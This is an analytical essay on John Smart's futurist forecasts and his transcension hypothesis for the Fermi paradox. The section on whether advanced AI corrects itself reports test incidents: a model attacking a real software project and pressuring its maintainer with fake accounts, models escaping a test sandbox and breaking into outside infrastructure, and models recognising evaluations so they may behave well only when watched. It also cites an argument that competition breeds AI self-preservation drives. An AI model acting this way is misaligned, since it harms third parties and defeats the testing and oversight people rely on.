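Smart used "uploading" for several things. In the 2003 slides, the weak form is "personality capture", due from 2020, in which software builds a model of its user from recorded speech and video. By 2050 it would cover personality, intentions and life history. The strong form, in which machines take on a person's "conscious architecture", would come only after 2060 and would at first be reversible. A chatbot trained on someone's messages arguably meets the weak definition, but Smart never said how closely the model had to resemble the person. For the strong form, nobody knows what a successful copy would have to preserve.

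By contrast, the sign he chose for 2060 itself, that an AI would claim to be self-aware, is easy to check, and chatbots met it long ago. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA, whose output included the claim that it was aware of its own existence, but few people took this for the technological singularity.

Language models learn from human writing, in which people often describe their own thoughts and feelings. A model that continues such text well will produce first-person claims of awareness whether or not it is aware. Developers can also train a model to deny being conscious or to say it is unsure, but the new answer doesn't show that anything else about the model has changed. Neither a claim nor a denial is therefore much evidence. A claim would be stronger evidence if it came from a system that had not been trained on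 human descriptions of consciousness, but companies train today's models on text that includes them.

In his 2026 essay, Smart writes that AI behaviour already includes primitive self-awareness, but also that AIs will "eventually" claim to be conscious, so his recent wording doesn't clarify the comparison.

### Does advanced AI correct itself?

Smart has long been optimistic about how advanced machines will behave. In 2003 he expected the technology of 2050 to be "rapidly self-correcting in its mistakes", and the autonomous intelligence of 2060 to be highly ethically constrained. In his 2026 essay he argues that people are domesticating machines much as they once domesticated animals, because developers and users find AIs that hallucinate or go rogue useless and discard them. He adds that AIs increasingly audit other AIs for bias, deception and security flaws. He also expects large central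 systems and millions of personal ones to keep each other in check, although he admits that the best personal AIs have "very little security today".

An incident in July 2026 fits poorly with this view. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when researchers asked the model separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so its ability to recognize the harm did not reliably restrain it.

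The test ran with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, so it is better evidence of the model's tendencies than of its behavior in ordinary use. *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) describes another case from the same month, in which two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

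Later Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed its scenario. Anthropic ran other tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026). This large improvement over a few months looks like the kind of selection Smart describes. But it came from developers and outside testers, so it is not evidence that AI systems left to themselves would correct one another.

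Some of the improvement may also reflect models recognising tests. The newer Claude models more often said that they were being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This weakens the comparison with domestic animals, because a breeder sees how a dog behaves every day, and the dog does not know that its behaviour will determine whether it is bred. If an AI can tell when people are judging it, selection may favour behaving well when tested over behaving well generally.

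Selection need not favour cooperation. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich summarise the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. Which outcome is likelier depends on what buyers and companies select for. Buyers who can see and punish bad conduct will favour trustworthy systems, but companies racing for profit may keep a dangerous one if it is useful enough.

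### Other forecasters' dates

Smart's date of 2060 is later than the best-known alternatives. Vinge's range ends in 2030, and Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg means roughly a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically can, a lower bar than Smart's autonomous, human-surpassing intelligence.

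The Oxford researcher Toby Ord thinks self-improving AI probably will not set off an intelligence explosion, and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, according to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July. That timeline would fit Smart's forecast better than Legg's estimate does, though "more than a decade" is still far short of 34 years.

If Legg is right, Vinge's range will have been correct and Kurzweil's prediction will have been off by a year or two. Smart's 2060 date could still be correct for full autonomy, but his description of the preceding decades, in which machines are still semi-intelligent in the 2040s, would be off by about twenty years.

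## Does the transcension hypothesis hold up?

In June 2002 Smart proposed that civilisations turn inward as an answer to the Fermi paradox. If intelligent life is common and the galaxy is more than ten billion years old, somebody should have spread across it by now, yet astronomers see no sign of anyone. His article, "Answering the Fermi Paradox", was part of a symposium that Walker (2002) announced. Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", from the same symposium, counts the potential lives lost with every delay in settling the stars, whereas Smart thought that civilisations would lose interest in the stars. Prisco (2002) summarised Smart's idea as saying that soon after a civilisation learns to contact others or expand, it also learns how to leave ordinary space-time for somewhere more attractive and does so.

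One precedent for the idea, described by Universe Today, is a scale that the cosmologist John Barrow proposed in 1998. It ranks civilisations by how small a thing they can manipulate, from objects their own size down to the structure of space and time. Smart added the claim that this move toward smaller scales is a stage of cosmic development that ends in a black hole. He set this out in "Evo Devo Universe?", written in 2008, and then in a journal paper, *The transcension hypothesis* (Smart, 2012). Smart writes in the paper's full title that advanced civilisations "invariably" leave our universe, but in the abstract he allows exceptions, which he calls developmental failures and expects to be very rare.

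The argument runs as follows:

1. The universe develops as well as evolves, so some of its later stages are predictable.
2. The most complex systems occupy ever smaller regions. Smart's sequence goes from matter spread throughout the universe to galaxies, stars, habitable zones, living planets, cities and, soon, intelligent machines.
3. Computing becomes denser and more efficient, moving to a new material whenever an old one reaches its limit.
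4. The densest possible computer is a black hole. Smart cites early work suggesting that a civilisation could reach the physical limits of computing in hundreds of years.
5. Black holes would suit advanced minds, which could use them to compute, to travel forward in time and to merge with other minds.
6. Nearly every civilisation therefore ends up in one, and outsiders stop seeing it.

### Small beginnings

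The regions in Smart's sequence shrink largely because of how he built it. Stars are parts of galaxies, planets orbit stars, and cities stand on planets. In any list that moves from wholes to their parts, each item is smaller than the one before it.

The list also leaves out what each system did after it appeared. Life probably began in a few places and now covers the Earth. Humans spread from Africa to every other continent. Transistors have become much smaller, but the data centres that hold them have grown. History supports the claim that new kinds of complexity start small, but the transcension hypothesis also requires that they don't expand later.

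Smart argues that one reason advanced civilizations will stay home is that they will run out of new things to discover in outer space. He relies on the astronomer Martin Harwit, who in 1981 used the repetition among known cosmic phenomena to estimate how many kinds remained undiscovered, much as ecologists estimate the number of unseen species. On Harwit's figures, nearly all kinds could be discovered by 2200.

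But a catalogue of kinds leaves out individual histories. Smart himself believes that every civilisation takes a unique path and learns things no other knows. If so, inhabited planets should be the most informative places in the universe, and a curious civilisation would have good reason to visit them. Even one that had lost interest in exploring might still want energy, raw materials or a second home.

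### What Chaisson's numbers measure

Smart's main numerical evidence comes from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who compares systems by their free energy rate density, Φ. This is the usable power flowing through a system divided by its mass. Smart reproduces these estimates:

| System | Φ (ergs per second per gram) |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Early Earth | 75 |
| Plants | 900 |
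| Human body | 20,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Modern society | 500,000 |
| Modern engines | 10<sup>5</sup>–10<sup>8</sup> |
| Intel 8080 chip, 1970s | 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Pentium II chip, 1990s | 10<sup>11</sup> |

Smart says that computers score about ten million times higher than human culture on this measure. By Chaisson's figures, the Pentium II scores 200,000 times higher than society and about 670,000 times higher than the brain. Smart gets close to ten million only by using his figure of 10<sup>12</sup> for a future autonomous computer and rounding society down to 10<sup>5</sup>. Elsewhere in the same chapter he puts society at perhaps 10<sup>7</sup>, which would cut the gap to 100,000. He also says that electronic signals are ten million times faster than nerve signals, but that comparison doesn't involve energy.

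Even the correct ratio depends on what one weighs. The Pentium II's figure equals 10,000 watts per gram. The chip drew a few tens of watts, so the calculation can include only a few milligrams of silicon. A complete 10-kilogram desktop computer drawing 100 watts has a ratio of 10<sup>5</sup> ergs per second per gram, slightly less than a brain's.

More fundamentally, Φ measures power and not thought. The best engines in the table beat the brain by several hundred times without computing anything. For a computer,

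computations per second per gram = Φ × computations per unit of energy.

If engineers redesign a chip to do the same work at the same speed on half the power, its efficiency doubles but its Φ halves, so the more efficient chip ranks lower on Chaisson's measure. Smart's STEM compression requires density and efficiency to rise together, and Φ values alone cannot show that they do.

The curve also does not lead to black holes. An isolated black hole with the mass of the Sun gives off almost no energy. One that swallows gas as fast as the pressure of its own radiation normally permits releases about 60,000 ergs per second per gram of its mass, less than a brain does per gram.

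### Could a mind use a black hole?

The case for black holes as computers comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd, who worked out the theoretical limits of computing. An ordinary computer loses time moving data between processor and memory. At the density of a black hole, changing one bit takes about as long as sending a signal across the whole system, so the delay disappears. As Smart acknowledges, Lloyd did not propose that all intelligence is heading toward black holes.

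Smart also turned to black holes because he thought quantum computers offered only a quadratic speedup over ordinary ones. That is right for general searches, but the known speedup is far greater for some problems, such as factoring large numbers.

Smart accepts that a civilization inside a black hole could not send even information back out, and calls the hole "a jail of its own choosing". Many physicists now expect the information to come out eventually in the faint radiation that black holes emit, but in a scrambled form that nobody knows how to read. A black hole of the Sun's mass would take about 10<sup>67</sup> years to evaporate. Smart argues that the inhabitants would not want to report back, because they would already have learned nearly everything they could from the universe.

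They would use the hole to skip forward in time. For a clock held still at distance *r* from the centre of a non-rotating black hole whose horizon has radius *r*<sub>s</sub>, the outside universe appears to run faster by a factor of

1/√(1 − *r*<sub>s</sub>/*r*).

To watch a million years pass in one year, a civilisation would have to hover outside a black hole at a radius only a trillionth larger than the horizon's, resisting enormous gravity the whole time. Someone who fell in instead would see only a limited stretch of outside history. In a non-rotating hole as massive as the one at the centre of the Milky Way, that person would reach the singularity about a minute after crossing the horizon.

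Smart's scenario takes far longer than that. He expects civilisations to meet when their black holes merge, after the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours have collapsed into one galaxy 50 to 100 billion years from now. He estimates that between two and two million civilisations would take part. He also considers a quicker version, in which civilisations travel to the giant black hole at the centre of their own galaxy, but thinks it less likely.

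Smart cites Stephen Hawking's speculation about intelligence built from structures smaller than atoms to explain how anything could survive inside a black hole. There are 25 powers of ten between the size of an atom and the Planck length, the scale at which present theories of space stop working, and nobody knows whether anything can be built in that range. His explanation therefore relies on physics that nobody has discovered. Physics near the centre of a black hole could be stranger than relativity suggests, but Smart would then have no firm basis for calling black holes ideal, because he infers their advantages from known physics.

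### Does the universe reproduce?

An embryo develops reliably because natural selection has acted on many earlier generations. For the universe to have the same kind of life cycle, it too would need ancestors. Smart bases this ancestry on cosmological natural selection, the physicist Lee Smolin's proposal that each black hole produces a new universe with slightly different physical constants. Universes that make many black holes leave many descendants, so after enough generations most universes should be good at making them.

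Smart adds intelligence to this scheme. In his version, civilisations gather what there is to know, compete and combine when their black holes merge, and help to form the next universe.

Smolin's theory doesn't need civilisations, because collapsing stars already make black holes. The Milky Way probably contains about 100 million of these black holes, while the highest estimate Smart uses for the galaxy is one million civilisations. If each civilisation made one black hole, they would add 1% to the total. Intelligence could matter to selection only if its black holes produced better universes, or if each civilisation made a great many. Smart prefers the first possibility, but has no mechanism for passing a civilisation's knowledge into a new universe. He calls his evo-devo framework a "just so" story that readers should treat with caution until someone can evaluate it more objectively.

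After Smart restated his views in an essay on the website Centauri Dreams, a reader named Alex challenged his biology in 2021. Smart had written that development grows more stable with age and complexity, just as adults are more predictable than children. Alex replied that culture makes adults conform, and that embryos with serious defects die early, so the survivors only seem more stable. Smart answered that old people with few social ties also settle into routines. He accepted that many early embryos fail, but thought that mature regulatory systems then add further stability.

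Smart has the stronger argument in this exchange for organisms, but it doesn't help him much with civilisations, since nobody has followed one to maturity. When Alex asked for evidence that "networks", rather than individuals or groups, are what progresses in evolution, Smart said the question might be difficult to answer well today. He pointed to genes that bacteria exchange and to the viral origin of perhaps a tenth of the human genome. Both show that lineages share material, but they don't show that the whole network advances towards a goal.

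### One exception is enough

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart sharpened the Fermi paradox by starting from the observation that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), the astronomer Jason Wright calculates that probes spreading from star to star at roughly the speed of the Voyager spacecraft could reach every star in the galaxy within two billion years. A single civilisation that began expanding that long ago could therefore have reached Earth by now.

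This is a severe test for any explanation based on what civilisations choose to do. Suppose *N* civilisations have arisen in the galaxy and each has a probability *p* of sending out such probes before it transcends. The chance that none does so is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

With ten civilisations, this stays above one half as long as *p* is below about 7%. With a million, *p* must be below about seven in ten million. Smart says the true number of civilisations is probably near the high end of his range, so *p* would have to meet the second limit. He would consider human development well regulated, yet about 3% of babies have a major birth defect, which is far above that limit.

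Smart can reply that failures become rare late in development, but a civilisation can launch probes early. Humans launched the Voyagers in 1977. Self-copying probes would need much better technology, but they need not be harder to build than an inhabited black hole. Smart can also reply that the interval between inventing such probes and inventing inhabited black holes is short, perhaps a few centuries. That would lower *p*, but any probes already launched would keep going after their makers had gone.

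Competition makes the problem worse. In a mailing-list discussion in June 2002, Eugen Leitl objected that aliens who neither expand nor use much power are not what one would expect from markets, game theory and Darwinian evolution. Groups that stay at home leave resources to groups that expand. Leitl could see only one way round this, a "singleton", or single power that controls the whole civilisation.

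The astronomer Milan Ćirković gave a partial answer in "Against the Empire" (2008), as Universe Today recounts. He contrasted an "empire" that keeps acquiring territory with a "city-state" that makes the best use of what it has, and argued that advanced societies would prefer the second. He may be right about most of them, but Leitl's objection holds if even a few prefer to expand.

Silence raises the same difficulty. In the 2008 chapter Smart predicts that mature civilisations will follow a "No-Broadcasting Directive". He thinks civilisations are valuable to each other because they have learned different things, and that a one-way message must make its recipients more alike. Advanced civilisations would therefore consider broadcasting wrong. Two-way conversation would be acceptable, but the distances between stars make it too slow. In the 2012 paper he connects this with the zoo hypothesis,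 the idea that older civilisations deliberately leave younger ones alone.

Smart expects information theory to prove that one-way messages reduce variety, but nobody has proved it, and human history suggests otherwise. Euclid's writings are a one-way message, yet readers have taken his geometry in many directions, including geometries that break his rules. People have also ignored the directive. From 1999 the Russian astronomer Alexander Zaitsev used a radio telescope in Ukraine to send greetings to nearby stars. Smart, who met him at a conference in 2010, notes that Zaitsev did not ask permission. The 2012 paper does allow for brief broadcasts from immature civilisations.

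### Other reasons for the silence

Smart's theory has many competitors. Webb's *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens . . . Where Is Everybody?* (2015) offers seventy-five solutions to the Fermi paradox, according to its subtitle. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence) divides the usual solutions into those in which planets like Earth are rare and those in which catastrophes cut civilisations short. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner proposed an early solution of the second kind in 1961, arguing that technological civilisations may not last long enough to make contact, according to Universe Today's *A Brief-ish History of SETI*. Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, has proposed that advanced AI ends them, Centauri Dreams reports in *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the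 Fermi Question?* (2024).

In several rival hypotheses, as in Smart's, advanced civilisations outgrow biology. Garrett's second proposal, published in 2025 in the same journal as Smart's paper, is that a civilisation whose technology develops exponentially may pass quickly through the stage that human instruments can recognise. Koberlein, in *Alien Civilizations May Only Be Detectable For A Cosmic Blink*, writes that this stage may last no more than a decade or two. Larrey and Puleio (2022), in *Transhumanism in a cosmic perspective*, consider whether becoming postbiological could be a "universal attractor", and discuss civilisations that upload their minds and retreat into virtual worlds. Smart told Universe Today that people often mistake his hypothesis for this idea of a virtual retreat, and that complex systems never withdraw completely into virtuality.

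A preprint from July 2026, *The Fermi paradox and the supercivilization hypothesis*, keeps transcension but calls it "unconstrained", and concludes that humans cannot detect civilisations that have undergone it. This avoids the problem that black holes pose for Smart's version, but it leaves astronomers even less to look for.

*Galactic Gradients* is the most interesting comparison because it shares Smart's assumption that advanced civilisations care above all about computing, but predicts that they will move in the opposite direction. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so computing takes less energy in the cold, and civilisations should drift towards the outer galaxy. The pursuit of efficient computation can reasonably lead to either prediction, which suggests that efficiency alone does not determine where a civilisation goes.

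All these theories predict a quiet sky, so the quiet sky does not favour Smart's. His also includes black holes, which are not needed to explain the silence. A civilisation that became small, or merely stopped leaking radio waves, would be just as hard to find as one in a black hole.

### What could telescopes find?

In the 2012 paper, Smart predicts that every civilisation will stop leaking radio, radar and television signals as it passes through its technological singularity. Testing this would require finding many leaking civilisations and watching them go quiet, but astronomers have found none. The astrophysicist Abraham Loeb told Universe Today that existing telescopes could detect beams like those of Cold War missile radar throughout the Milky Way. Ordinary broadcasts are much fainter, and today's instruments would struggle to pick them up even from the nearest stars.

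Loeb also suggested that a planet might go quiet for a more ordinary reason, since humans have moved much of their communication into cables and optical fibres. A signal that stopped would therefore be weak evidence for transcension, but one that continued for thousands of years after its senders had built superhuman machines would count heavily against the hypothesis.

Smart's other main prediction concerns the galactic habitable zone, the part of the galaxy where complex life could arise. The oldest civilisations should have arisen in its inner ring and mostly gone by now, leaving fewer planets with signs of life there than farther out. No telescope can check this. The James Webb Space Telescope can examine the atmospheres of some rocky planets around nearby stars, but the galactic centre is about 26,000 light years away. Exploding stars are also more common towards the centre and could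 sterilise planets there, which would produce the same pattern.

It is also not obvious why the signs of life should vanish. A civilisation that departed would leave its plants and microbes behind unless it used up the whole planet. If it compressed an Earth-sized planet into a black hole, the black hole would have a radius of about 9 millimetres and would pull on its star exactly as the planet had. Astronomers would then be looking for a planet's gravity without a visible planet.

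Existing surveys come closest to testing the 2008 chapter's suggestion that extremely compact objects might be travelling towards the galactic centre. When a dark object passes in front of a star, its gravity briefly makes the star look brighter. Astronomers have found many objects this way, including some with the mass of a planet, but they usually can't tell from the brightening whether such an object is a cold planet or a tiny black hole. If a large number of them were heading for the centre, that would be hard to explain by ordinary means, but measuring their paths is much harder than detecting them.

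Heat may be a better clue. Loeb points out that the laws of thermodynamics require even the most advanced civilisation to produce waste. Infrared telescopes can already search for waste heat, at least from very large users of energy. If they found one civilisation spread across many stars, Smart's "invariably" would be wrong. They have confirmed none so far, as he would expect, but an uninhabited galaxy would look the same.
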